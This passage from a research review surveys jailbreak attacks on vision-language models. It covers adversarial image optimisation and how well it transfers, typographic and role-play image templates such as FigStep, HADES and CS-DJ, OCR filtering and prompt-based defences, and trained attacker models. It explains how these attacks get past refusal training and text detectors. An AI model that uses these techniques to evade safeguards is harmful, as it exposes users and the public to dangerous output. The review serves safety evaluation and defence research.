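which means that no colour value may move by more than $\varepsilon$. Papers usually scale colours to run from 0 to 1 and write the bound as a fraction such as 8/255, or eight levels. A value of 100 can then end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Projected gradient descent, the usual method, repeats the step

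$$x \leftarrow \Pi\big(x - \eta\,\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted one.

The bound matters if the image has to avoid raising another person's suspicion, for example on a website that someone's AI assistant will read. A user who wants to jailbreak a model directly can upload any image.

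### The first attacks

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., June 2023) compared text and image attacks on early chat models. Existing text optimisers mostly failed. To find out whether the models were robust or the attacks weak, Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2, an older model, that brute-force search had already solved. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%, so the attacks were weak. They conjectured that a better text attack would succeed, and GCG appeared the following month.

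Carlini and colleagues' image attack made LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4 produce a chosen toxic phrase every time, within 500 steps. LLaVA needed the smallest changes to the image. They call it ten times as vulnerable as the other models, although the difference they measured was roughly three to five times.

Qi and colleagues showed that a single image could have a much broader effect. They optimised it to make 66 derogatory sentences more likely, with no requests in the loss. They then tested the image on MiniGPT-4 with 40 harmful instructions, most of them unrelated to those sentences, and judged the answers by hand.

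| Type of instruction | Ordinary image | Optimised image, no bound | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Harm to humanity as a whole | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The model often complied even with the ordinary image, so the optimised image accounts for only part of each rate. The text attack did worse throughout, despite using about 12 times as much computation. But it used AutoPrompt's algorithm, which is weaker than GCG, and Qi and colleagues warn that better text optimisers might narrow the gap.

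Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, made the comparison with GCG. Their aim was to control a model's behaviour more generally, so besides jailbreaks they made images that forced it to output a fixed sentence, reveal the user's input or repeat a false claim. These are their results for two of the tasks on a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 13B Chat:

| Attack | Outputs the fixed sentence exactly | Complies with harmful requests |
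|---|---|---|
| Unmodified image | 0% | 4% |
| Image, at most 2 levels of change | 0% | 8% |
| Image, at most 4 levels | 94% | 76% |
| Image, at most 8 levels | 99% | 92% |
| Image, at most 32 levels | 100% | 90% |
| Image, no bound | 100% | 64% |
| GCG suffix | 13.5% | 82% |

Optimizing images gave far more exact control over the model's output than GCG, but only a modest advantage for jailbreaks. Removing the limit on how much the image could change made the jailbreak less effective. After reading the failed responses, Bailey and colleagues suspect that the image had overfitted to the agreeable opening in the training data, so the model produced that opening without answering the request. GCG can also produce an agreeable opening with no answer after it.

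In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) optimised a harmless-looking image until the vision encoder represented it much like a harmful one. They needed access only to the encoder, not to the language model.

### Testing whether images transfer

The early evidence on transfer was mixed. Qi and colleagues found that an image made on one VLM raised the share of toxic outputs on two others, for example from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP and from 9.2% to 17.9% on LLaVA. These figures are for the best of four images on each pair of models, and they measure offensive language, which is easier to elicit than useful help with a harmful request. Bailey and colleagues tried to transfer their fixed-sentence attack, a much harder test, and had a 0% success rate. An image optimised on two models succeeded on them 99.8% and 80.6% of the time, but never on a third.

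*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, which Bailey also worked on. It covered more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 built for the study. Most came from the Prismatic family, which combines different vision encoders, language models and training methods, so the team could check which of these affected transfer. They placed no bound on the images and optimised each for 50,000 steps. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and useful the answers were. The team compared this score with the score for the image before optimisation, so that adding an image could not count as a success by itself.

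They attacked 30 of the models one at a time. Every attack succeeded on its target model in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. The images had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or language model with the target. Changing the starting image or the training requests made no difference either.

Optimising an image against several models at once didn't make it transfer to others. For each of three groups of eight VLMs, Schaeffer and colleagues optimised one image against the whole group. This took about as many steps as attacking a single model, and the image jailbroke all eight, but it failed on every model outside the group.

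They then looked for transfer where it should be easiest. Four VLMs started with identical weights and trained on the same data, but three also received additional data. An image made on the model without the additional data raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the model used to make the image was about 87.5%.

Even small differences in training could prevent transfer. Some developers train the connector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. An image made on a model trained jointly from the start did not transfer to one whose connector was first trained alone, although both models started from the same weights. More training on the same data also weakened transfer. An image made on a model after one pass through its training data raised the score only from about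 30% to 40% when tested on the model after three passes.

Strong transfer appeared only when the team attacked several models very similar to the target. They took nine VLMs that each differed from a common version in one detail of training, optimised an image on eight and tested it on the ninth. The score was close to the maximum, except on the model whose connector had been trained separately, where the image still failed. An outsider would rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

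Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility that transferable images exist. They used a simple form of optimisation, lacked the computing power to try more elaborate ones, and tested no closed models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that Rando and colleagues independently found the same lack of transfer in 2024.

### Two explanations for the failure

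Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the large search space that makes images easy to optimise also stops them transferring to other models. With so many possible images, the search can find one that exploits accidental details of a particular model, or one that works on eight models at once without relying on anything they share with a ninth. This would explain why attacking eight models was no harder than attacking one.

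Gupta and colleagues instead argue that an attack can transfer when it changes the input that models share, but usually not when it changes a model's internal representation. In their example, one model represents an input $x$ as a list of $H$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, and computes its output as $w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second model computes the same output from a rotated version of that representation. Any change to $x$ therefore affects both outputs equally, but adding the same $\delta$ to both representations changes the first model's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$, where $Q$ is the rotation that turns the second model's representation back into the first's.

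If $Q$ is random and $\delta$ is the strongest attack on the first model, the effect on the second is as likely to help the attacker as to hinder them. As a share of the effect on the first model, its average size is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For $H = 4{,}096$, a common size in language models with about 7 billion parameters, this is 1.2%.

An image is an input, however, and every VLM receives the same pixels. In the paper's own tests, pixel attacks transferred between image classifiers. Gupta and colleagues answer that the language model inside a VLM receives only the connector's output, which is specific to each VLM, so an image acts on the language model like a change to the representation.

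Two experiments support this. In the first, the team optimised vectors and inserted them among a language model's token embeddings, without an image. These attacks worked on the model they were optimised on but mostly failed on others with embeddings of the same size. In the second, the team optimised GCG suffixes on pairs of Prismatic VLMs and tested them on 14 others from the same family. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and seemed to depend on whether the models shared a language model, with little sign that the vision encoder mattered. Text attacks could therefore transfer where image attacks had failed, though no more reliably than suffixes transfer between language models.

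Both explanations could be right. The connector's role would explain why attacks failed to transfer between models that differed only in how the connector was trained, which the size of the search space does not obviously explain. But if the connector were the only cause, restricting the kinds of image the search can produce should make little difference, and more recent attacks suggest that it makes a large difference.

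### The disputed 2024 result

Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) reported strong transfer in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, a few months before Schaeffer and colleagues' study. They optimised images jointly on three versions of MiniGPT-4 using 25 requests, then tested them on four other VLMs with 100 new requests. The best-known figures combine the results from two images, apparently counting a success if either image worked.

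| Target | Average of the two images | Two images combined | Combined, direct harmful answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 42% | 59% | 59% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 30% | 59% | 25% |
| InstructBLIP | 19% | 33% | 6% |
| LLaVA | 21% | 28% | 28% |

The difference between the last two columns comes from answers that only partly addressed or merely repeated the request. Niu and colleagues also count these as successes, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues required an answer to be both harmful and useful.

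The more serious problem is that Niu and colleagues don't report how often the four targets complied without the optimised images. Schaeffer and colleagues found that their own VLMs gave harmful answers about 25% of the time without an attack, close to the rate reported for LLaVA. They also took the request from Niu and colleagues' published example of a successful transfer to LLaVA, sent it with no image, and got an almost identical answer.

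The two papers describe Niu and colleagues' 2024 method differently, and the published descriptions aren't enough to resolve the disagreement. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the study counted any answer that didn't begin with a listed refusal phrase as a success and started its search from harmful pictures, which could have inflated the results. Niu and colleagues write that they counted irrelevant answers as failures and that the search could start from a plain grey image.

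The choice of models doesn't obviously explain the disagreement. InstructBLIP uses the same type of vision encoder as MiniGPT-4 and is also available with the Vicuna language model, yet it had the lowest rate of directly harmful answers. The 59% for mPLUG-Owl2 is stronger evidence, since all of those answers were directly harmful, but without a baseline we can't know how many of them the images caused. Niu and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence of transfer, and they contradict the larger study less clearly than the headline figures suggest.

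### Attacks designed to transfer, and attacks that add text

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger counter-evidence. It presents UltraBreak, an attack optimised on a single model, Qwen2-VL-7B. UltraBreak restricts the kinds of pattern the search can produce, and its loss rewards answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. On five other open VLMs, its average success rate on AdvBench requests was 52%, compared with 6% for plain requests. On SafeBench, another test set, the rates were 71% and 41%.

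UltraBreak also changes the text of the request, so the image can't take credit for the whole increase. The researchers separated the two effects on four of the open models that played no part in the optimisation. These are the results on AdvBench:

| Target | Plain request | Changed text, no image | Changed text, unrestricted image | Changed text, UltraBreak image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 71.9% |
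| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |

On LLaVA, nearly all of the effect comes from the text, but on the other three models the image adds between 28 and 62 points. The unrestricted image serves as a control, since it was also optimised on Qwen2-VL with the new loss, but without the restrictions. It adds much less, so the effect can't come simply from including an image. This is good evidence that gradient-optimised images can transfer between different families of open VLMs, and that Schaeffer and colleagues' negative result depended partly on how they optimised their images.

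The restrictions caused shapes resembling letters to appear in the images. Bailey and colleagues saw something similar in 2023 when they optimised a patch to work anywhere in an image, though this succeeded only when the patch covered about half the image or more. Cui and colleagues suggest that such shapes transfer because many VLMs learn to read text in images. If so, the attack partly relies on a weakness that typographic images exploit without gradients. On SafeBench, the typographic template FigStep averaged 67% across the same five models, only four points below UltraBreak, although it needs a new image for every request.

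UltraBreak did much less well on three small commercial models. The researchers used a milder set of requests, and the average success rate rose from 20% to 32%:

| Target | Plain request | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |

They report no test of the changed text alone on these models, so the image could account for all 12 points, some of them, or none.

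Optimising an image and a suffix together doesn't by itself improve transfer. Cui and colleagues tested UMK, an earlier attack that does this, using the same source model. On SafeBench, UMK succeeded 98% of the time on that model but 20% on the other five, where plain requests succeeded about twice as often. In most cases, the optimised input was apparently so unusual that it made the other models less likely to help. Cui and colleagues also reran Qi and colleagues' method, whose image lowered compliance from 18% to 1% even on the model it was made on. That method optimises the image to make derogatory sentences more likely, which evidently doesn't necessarily make a newer model follow harmful instructions.

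Niu and colleagues combined images and text differently, using an optimised image to find jailbreak text for Llama 2. A single text derived from the image succeeded on 34% of test requests, and at least one of 20 such texts succeeded on 93%. A GCG suffix succeeded on 84% with only one attempt. The method still shows that solving the easier image problem first can shorten a search for text.

*Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports better results on a commercial model than UltraBreak does. Its attack, which uses images altered with the help of open VLMs, succeeded on Gemini 38% to 53% of the time, depending on the test set, while the basic attack used for comparison stayed below 5%. Those rates are for the whole attack and can't be credited to the image alone. Among later work on transfer, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) presents its attacks as highly transferable to leading VLMs, and *Jailbreak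 Connectivity* (2026) aims for jailbreaks that are diverse as well as transferable.

### Testing models with optimised images

Developers who test their own VLM don't need the attack to transfer from another model, but it nearly always works. If every model complies within 500 steps, developers can't use the success rate to tell which is safer or whether a new version is an improvement. The size of the smallest image change that works may be more informative, since a more robust model should need a larger one. On Bailey and colleagues' version of LLaVA, for instance, the success rate jumped from 8% to 76% when the limit on each pixel's change rose from two levels to four.

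Testers without the weights have to make their images on an open model. If an image fails on a closed model, they can't tell whether that model resists this kind of attack or the image was specific to the open one. The service might also resize, compress or clean images before the model receives them. Qi and colleagues tested a cleaning method that adds noise to an image and reconstructs it with an image generator. For an image with no bound, the share of toxic outputs fell from 66% to between 31% and 34%, about the same as for an ordinary image. The cleaning was less dependable for an image with a bound of 16 levels, where the share fell from 54% to between 38% and 50%, depending on the amount of noise.

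Attributing a success on a closed model to the optimised image requires two comparisons, one with the plain request and one with the same text and an ordinary image. The second is necessary because Li and colleagues found that even a blank image can raise compliance.

The same caution applies when a paper uses a transferred image as a baseline for a new black-box attack. A low score for the image shows that the new attack is more practical when the tester doesn't have the weights, but not that the closed model is robust to optimised images or that the new attack would find more weaknesses in a model whose weights the tester has.

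Closed products built on open VLMs are a partial exception. Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer between closely related models, and a company that trains an open model on additional data creates a close relative of a model that attackers can download. Even if the language model is secret, attackers can optimise images against a publicly available vision encoder, as Shayegani and colleagues did. Keeping the final weights private may therefore protect such a product less than it protects a model trained entirely in-house.

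## How do image templates work, and what do they miss?

An image template is a fixed visual form that can carry any request. It needs no gradients, so anyone who can upload an image to a commercial service can use it. Later papers repeatedly use four such methods as baselines: FigStep, HADES (apart from its gradient stage), Visual-RolePlay and CS-DJ.

All four test whether a VLM's refusal training, which mostly uses text, carries over to images. Visual training teaches the model that a picture of a word means the same as the word, so the model may interpret a request in a picture correctly but fail to refuse it.

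### The same words as text and as an image

FigStep puts the request in an image as text and adds a harmless typed message that refers to the image. It also rewords the request from a question into a task for the model to complete. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) tested the attack on SafeBench, a set of 500 questions that they had GPT-4 write on ten topics. People judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful if any of five tries worked.

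| Target | Plain question | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna 7B | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna 13B | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Average | 44.8% | 82.5% |

The averages hide large differences between topics. Three of the ten topics ask for expert advice, which the models often gave anyway. On the other seven, FigStep raised the rate for MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 from 5.1% to 76.9%, which is much stronger evidence of a gap than the overall average. CogVLM's low starting rate is also misleading, because the model handled typed questions badly and often replied that the image contained no such information.

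To find the cause, Gong and colleagues took 50 of the questions and changed one part of the attack at a time.

| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5 13B | MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| All of FigStep's words, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| FigStep's image without the typed message | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| Original question as an image, with a request to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
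| FigStep | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The second and last rows contain the same words, so the difference between them comes from showing the request as an image. That difference is 32 points on LLaVA and 60 on MiniGPT-4. The 82-point difference on CogVLM is less informative because that model has trouble with typed questions.

When the image showed the original question without FigStep's rewording, LLaVA and CogVLM complied less often than when they received the question as text. In a similar comparison on five models, *Visual-RolePlay* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that moving the question into an image raised the success rate on three and lowered it on two. FigStep therefore seems to need both the image and the rewording.

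Gong and colleagues also compared how the models represent harmful and harmless requests. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the representations formed separate groups when the requests were typed but overlapped when FigStep turned them into images. In CogVLM, they overlapped even as text. The LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 results would fit a failure to recognise harm in images, but they are weak evidence because the comparison reduces the representations to two dimensions, which can hide a real separation.

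If the gap comes from missing training data, adding such data should narrow it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on harmful and harmless requests that involved reading or describing images. They report that the model then gave far fewer harmful answers under HADES and kept its general abilities. The new data covered the skills that HADES exploits, so the result may not extend to other kinds of image attack.

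### Rendered words compared with pictures

An image can show a harmful idea as words or as a scene. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *MM-SafetyBench*, using 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. They removed the key phrase from each question and supplied it as a generated picture, rendered text, or both. The first column of results below gives their averages for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The second averages only the eight scenarios with plainly harmful requests, leaving out politics and legal, financial and health advice.

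| Form of the request | All 13 scenarios | Eight plainly harmful scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 41.0% | 11.4% |
| Generated picture | 45.4% | 16.1% |
| Rendered text | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Both | 72.1% | 55.6% |

Rendered text accounts for nearly all of the increase, and the result is almost the same for the 13-billion-parameter version. One possible reason is that a generated picture often can't convey an abstract phrase precisely enough for the model to identify the request. The attack may then fail even if the model's refusal training is weak.

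Liu and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5 with photographs unrelated to the request. It complied with about 5.1% of requests about illegal activity and 2.3% of those involving hate speech. Without an image, the smaller version complied at similar rates (5.3% and 3.8%). This seems to conflict with the finding, described earlier, that a blank image doubled LLaVA-1.5's compliance on the HADES dataset. The two tests used different requests and judges, so the effect of an irrelevant image may depend on either.

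HADES moves the harmful keyword from the typed instruction into an image and then strengthens the image in stages. Li and colleagues measured each stage on their 750 instructions:

| Stage | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA with Llama 2 | Gemini Pro Vision | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction, plus its keyword as rendered text | 65.6% | 31.1% | 34.4% | 1.7% |
| Keyword removed from the instruction | 58.1% | 37.6% | 51.3% | 3.2% |
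| Generated picture added | 78.5% | 64.9% | 71.6% | 15.1% |
| Gradient-optimised image added | 90.3% | 82.5% | – | – |

Removing the keyword from the text helped the attack against Gemini, which read the rendered word well, but not against LLaVA-1.5, which often misread it. Li and colleagues retried the open models up to five times until they named the keyword, so the attack success rates for open and closed models aren't directly comparable.

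Adding a generated picture to the rendered text raised LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate by 20 points in HADES but by less than one point in *MM-SafetyBench*. Differences between the pictures probably explain much of this gap. *MM-SafetyBench* generated its pictures from the key phrase alone, while HADES has GPT-4 revise the picture's description over several rounds to make the scene more harmful. The success rate rose with the number of revisions on all the models compared.

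The gradient stage adds 12 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 18 on the version with Llama 2. Li and colleagues could not run it on Gemini or GPT-4V because they didn't have the weights, so HADES's results on those two models come entirely from its black-box stages.

### Characters and unrelated pictures

Visual-RolePlay adapts the role-play templates of 2023 to images. The image contains a generated character, a description of that character, and the request, while the typed message asks the model to answer as the character. Ma and colleagues used 320 HarmBench requests to compare it with the same role-play in text and with the plain requests, each accompanied by a blank image.

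| Target | Plain request | FigStep | Role-play in text | Visual-RolePlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 11.7% | 27.4% | 39.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 27.8% | 10.1% | 30.3% |
| OmniLMM-12B | 30.6% | 23.7% | 27.4% | 31.6% |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 11.4% | 30.9% | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 6.6% | 31.2% | 27.1% | 37.9% |

On LLaVA-1.6, nearly all of the gain came from the role-play, since putting it in an image added only two points. On InternVL, the text version did better than the image version. The image made a clear difference on Qwen and Gemini. On OmniLMM, no form of attack did much better than asking directly. The abstract reports an average margin of 14.3 points over the strongest baselines, but that is over the *MM-SafetyBench* images. Over FigStep, the average margin on HarmBench is about seven points.

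A second experiment varied the parts of the image on four open models, using a different set of requests. The full attack had an average success rate of 31.8%. The average was 23.4% with the character's description but no picture, and 16.6% with a picture of a harmless person. A mismatched picture was worse than none, which suggests that the picture works by supporting the role. Small differences deserve little weight because the paper reports both 28.3% and 24.5% for what appears to be the same attack on InternVL.

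According to the paper, the attack has two limits. Models that are bad at following instructions or understanding images can't play the role, and the attack depends on how well a language model and an image generator can produce the character.

CS-DJ splits a request into parts, renders each part as text and places them among pictures unrelated to the request. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested CS-DJ and HADES on the 750 instructions of the HADES dataset in *Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking*. They ran each attack six times and reported both the average success rate and the share of instructions for which at least one run succeeded.

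| Target | HADES, average | HADES, any of six | CS-DJ, average | CS-DJ, any of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.1% | 12.0% | 57.8% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.5% | 10.1% | 42.2% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4V | 20.3% | 45.1% | 45.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.2% | 14.8% | 64.1% | 81.5% |

They then separated the effects of splitting the request and adding pictures on GPT-4o, with a single run for each condition:

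| Images GPT-4o received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole request as rendered text | 3.2% |
| Request split into parts | 18.8% |
| Parts, with images of random noise | 20.0% |
| Parts, with one related picture repeated | 24.7% |
| Parts, with several related pictures | 32.5% |
| Parts, with several unrelated pictures | 43.7% |

Yang and colleagues explain this with their distraction hypothesis, that a complex image weakens the model's defences by giving it more to process. The noise images support part of this account, because they filled the same space and had almost no effect. The pictures apparently have to contain something the model can recognise.

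The abstract goes further and attributes the effect to the complexity of the pictures instead of their content, but the experiment can't establish that. The related pictures resembled both the request and one another, so the unrelated pictures were both less relevant and more varied. Either difference could explain the extra 11 points. An image full of unconnected pictures is also unusual, so the model may have had no safety training on anything like it.

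The typed message also contributes to the attack's success. When Yang and colleagues reduced it to its basic task, the attack success rate fell from 43.7% to 32.0%. Splitting a request may also make it milder. For example, one published success on GPT-4o is a general overview of how to hide one file inside another, which is textbook material.

The paper reports that splitting the request too finely lowered the success rate, perhaps because the model lost track of the parts or recognised the original intent. The paper's measure of how much a set of pictures distracts the model also failed to predict success when more than one feature of the image changed.

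Whether harmful pictures make these attacks more effective depends on the pictures' purpose. HADES and Visual-RolePlay do better with harmful pictures, which help convey the request or the role, so changing them removes information. CS-DJ does better with irrelevant pictures, and using them loses no information because the rendered text already contains everything the model needs.

### Reading the text in the image

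Because all four methods put some or all of the request in the image as text, a service can try to detect the request. Optical character recognition (OCR) software finds the letters in an image and converts them to ordinary text. A second program, usually a text classifier, then judges whether that text is harmful. Detection fails if the OCR software misses or misreads the text, or if the second program misjudges it.

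Gong and colleagues tested both steps on FigStep images. The OCR program read the text in 89% of them, but Llama 2 classified only 40% of the extracted text as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 30%. Some misses are unsurprising, since three of SafeBench's ten topics involve requests for expert advice, which a filter for toxic text is unlikely to block.

A detector can't reject every image that contains text, because people often use VLMs to read receipts, screenshots and scanned pages. Judging the text by its meaning also causes false alarms, because people upload news reports about crimes, pages from history books and abusive messages they have received. The words in such images are often more alarming than anything the user would type.

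Gong and colleagues did not measure how often their detector flagged harmless images. The cost depends heavily on how rare attacks are. If a share $\pi$ of images are attacks, and the detector flags a share $d$ of the attacks and $f$ of the harmless images, then the share of flagged images that really are attacks is

$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

With the first classifier, the two steps together would catch about 36% of FigStep images ($0.89 \times 0.40$). Suppose, using invented numbers, that one image in 10,000 is an attack and that the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless images. Out of a million images, it would catch 36 of the 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, or nearly 280 for each attack caught. A service could hardly refuse all of those users, but it could send the flagged images to a slower, more accurate check.

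On 50 SafeBench questions, FigStep succeeded 34% of the time against GPT-4V, compared with 18% for the plain questions. On GPT-4o the rates were 48% and 28%. These gaps are small for a sample of 50 questions. A variant designed to avoid text detection reached 70% on GPT-4V and 62% on GPT-4o. OpenAI reported using an OCR tool with GPT-4V, but outsiders can't tell how much of the model's resistance came from that tool.

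Other defences leave the image unchanged and warn the model. Liu and colleagues placed a short safety instruction before each request, and the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 7B fell from 77.3% to 15.7%. The instruction had less effect on other models, apparently because they were worse at following instructions. The test used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how often the warning would make the model refuse harmless ones. Ma and colleagues added a similar warning to LLaVA-1.6. FigStep's success rate fell from 15.0% to 4.3%, but Visual-RolePlay's fell only from 38.0% to 30.0%.

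Gong and colleagues tested adding random noise to the image as a defence. The noise lowered FigStep's success rate by at most six percentage points on three models. It also caused each model to answer one or two fewer of 30 ordinary image questions correctly.

### Fixed form and single attempts

Liao and colleagues argue for a better approach than these methods because fixed templates reveal only a narrow part of a model's weaknesses, a single attack is easy to detect, and earlier methods treat text and images independently.

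The first criticism is largely right. If a developer trains a model to refuse FigStep images, a low FigStep score afterwards shows little about any other kind of image. Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, add that developers can recognise a fixed attack by its layout as well as its words. But the templates do vary somewhat. CS-DJ uses a different random collection of pictures for each run, and Gong and colleagues tried FigStep with ten rewordings of its typed message. The rewordings raised the success rate from 82% to 100% on 50 questions about illegal activity that MiniGPT-4 had always refused as text, though they also gave the attack many more tries.

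Testers can allow more than one attempt, and HADES's success rate on GPT-4V more than doubled with six runs. But most of these methods don't use the target's refusals to improve later attempts. FigStep and CS-DJ don't adapt to the target's answers, and HADES revises its picture based on how harmful it looks, without checking whether the target complied. One version of Visual-RolePlay does use the target's responses. It tests candidate characters on a target, writes new ones based on the most successful, and keeps one character for all requests. On LLaVA-1.6, that character succeeded on 45.0% of test requests, compared with 38.0% for characters written separately for each request. It also succeeded on 25% to 33% of requests on three other models.

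Attacks that adapt to refusals can succeed much more often than fixed ones. Cui, Pang and colleagues ran several attacks on GPT-4o using the *MM-SafetyBench* questions. The fixed methods had one attempt each and succeeded 10% to 14% of the time. Two other methods rewrote the image and text after each answer. One reached 54% in four rounds, and the other reached 62% in three. Some of this gain comes from the additional attempts, since the researchers didn't give the fixed methods the same number.

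In all four earlier methods, the typed message directs the model to the image, so the claim that they ignore the interaction between text and images is overstated. Gong and colleagues showed that FigStep's image and typed message work much better together than the image does alone. VERA-V also uses rendered text, unrelated pictures and a fixed typed message. It differs mainly in learning what text to render and what to depict.

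### Reusing the same attack on newer models

Like text templates, image templates take little effort to make, and testers can reuse them unchanged on newer models. Gong and colleagues prepared 50 FigStep questions in 53 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the rewording. They proposed the method as a convenient baseline for testing whether safety training covers images.

HADES shows that such reuse can be useful. Yang and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' test with the original code, the same 750 instructions and the same type of judge. On GPT-4V, HADES's average success rate was 20.3%, close to the original 15.1%, so the repetition seems sound. Google had withdrawn Gemini Pro Vision, so Yang and colleagues used the newer Gemini 1.5 Flash instead. The success rate was 9.2%, compared with 71.6% on the older model, which is good evidence that the newer model resisted this attack much better.

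In the 2026 tests, HADES succeeded on 12.8% of the *MM-SafetyBench* questions with GPT-4o and 4.2% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, although Li and colleagues had predicted that it would become more effective as models got better at reading text in images. The benchmark's own images succeeded on 10.1% with GPT-4o and 3.7% with Gemini. FigStep reached 14.4% on GPT-4o. Its Gemini results can't be used because the paper reporting these tests prints identical figures for all 13 scenarios, presumably a copying error.

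Most of the remaining successes are in areas where companies' policies differ or the harm is debatable. On GPT-4o, HADES succeeded on 50.5% of requests for pornography and 35.3% of those about political lobbying, but only 1.0% of those about illegal activity. Developers have evidently improved at refusing plainly criminal requests in these forms. They may have trained on the published templates, as seems to have happened with the text templates of 2023, or their safety training may now cover images more generally. Testing with a fixed attack can't show which explanation is correct.

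An average success rate can also hide a serious weakness. In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) tested FigStep on Llama 4, an open model family from Meta. The attack succeeded on 9.1% of general harmful requests but on 75% of those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, although the same requests rarely worked as text. The team works at Enkrypt AI, a security company with a commercial interest in finding such failures, and a single model judged the answers. Even so, the contrast shows why testers should report results for specialist subjects separately.

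Scores from different set-ups are much less comparable. FigStep's success rate on GPT-4o is 48% in Gong and colleagues' tests, which used 50 questions with several tries each, and 14.4% in the 2026 tests, which used 1,680 different questions with one try each. The ranking of the methods also changes. Ma and colleagues found Visual-RolePlay ahead of FigStep on all five of their models. Gong and colleagues found the reverse on MiniGPT-4, where FigStep scored 82% and Visual-RolePlay 14% on questions about illegal activity. Each method did better in the paper that introduced it, and MiniGPT-4 may also have been too weak to role-play, a limit that Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

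A low success rate can also mean that the model failed to understand the image. Liu and colleagues found that some models seemed safe because they misread the text or described the picture instead of answering. The researchers therefore also recorded how often each model refused. None of the 12 models tested had both a low success rate and a high refusal rate. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) likewise assesses whether a model responds reliably before judging its safety. It also labels how well the text and the image each conceal the harm, so testers can look for a gap between the two without relying on one fixed form of image.

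## What changes when an attacker learns a distribution of attacks?

One successful jailbreak shows that a model has a weakness, but not how many different attacks can exploit it. The same harmful answer might be reachable through a single odd sentence or thousands of unrelated ones. If developers train the model to refuse the attack they know about, they can't tell how many others still work.

VERA and VERA-V train a language model, the attacker, to write many different jailbreaks for the same request. Lochab and colleagues argue that methods that search for one prompt at a time can only confirm isolated failures, whereas samples from a trained attacker can show how many kinds of failure there are. Knowing the range of failures matters more for repairing a model than for deciding whether to release it, since one reliable attack may be enough reason not to.

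### A high success rate can hide a narrow attack

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) illustrate the gap between success and variety in *Stable-GFlowNet*. They trained several attackers to draw toxic answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and sampled 1,024 prompts from each. They then grouped the successful prompts by meaning and counted the groups. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method that maximises a score, while a GFlowNet learns to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its score.

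| Training method | Success rate | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The success rates are almost identical, but PPO had found only three attacks and kept repeating them.

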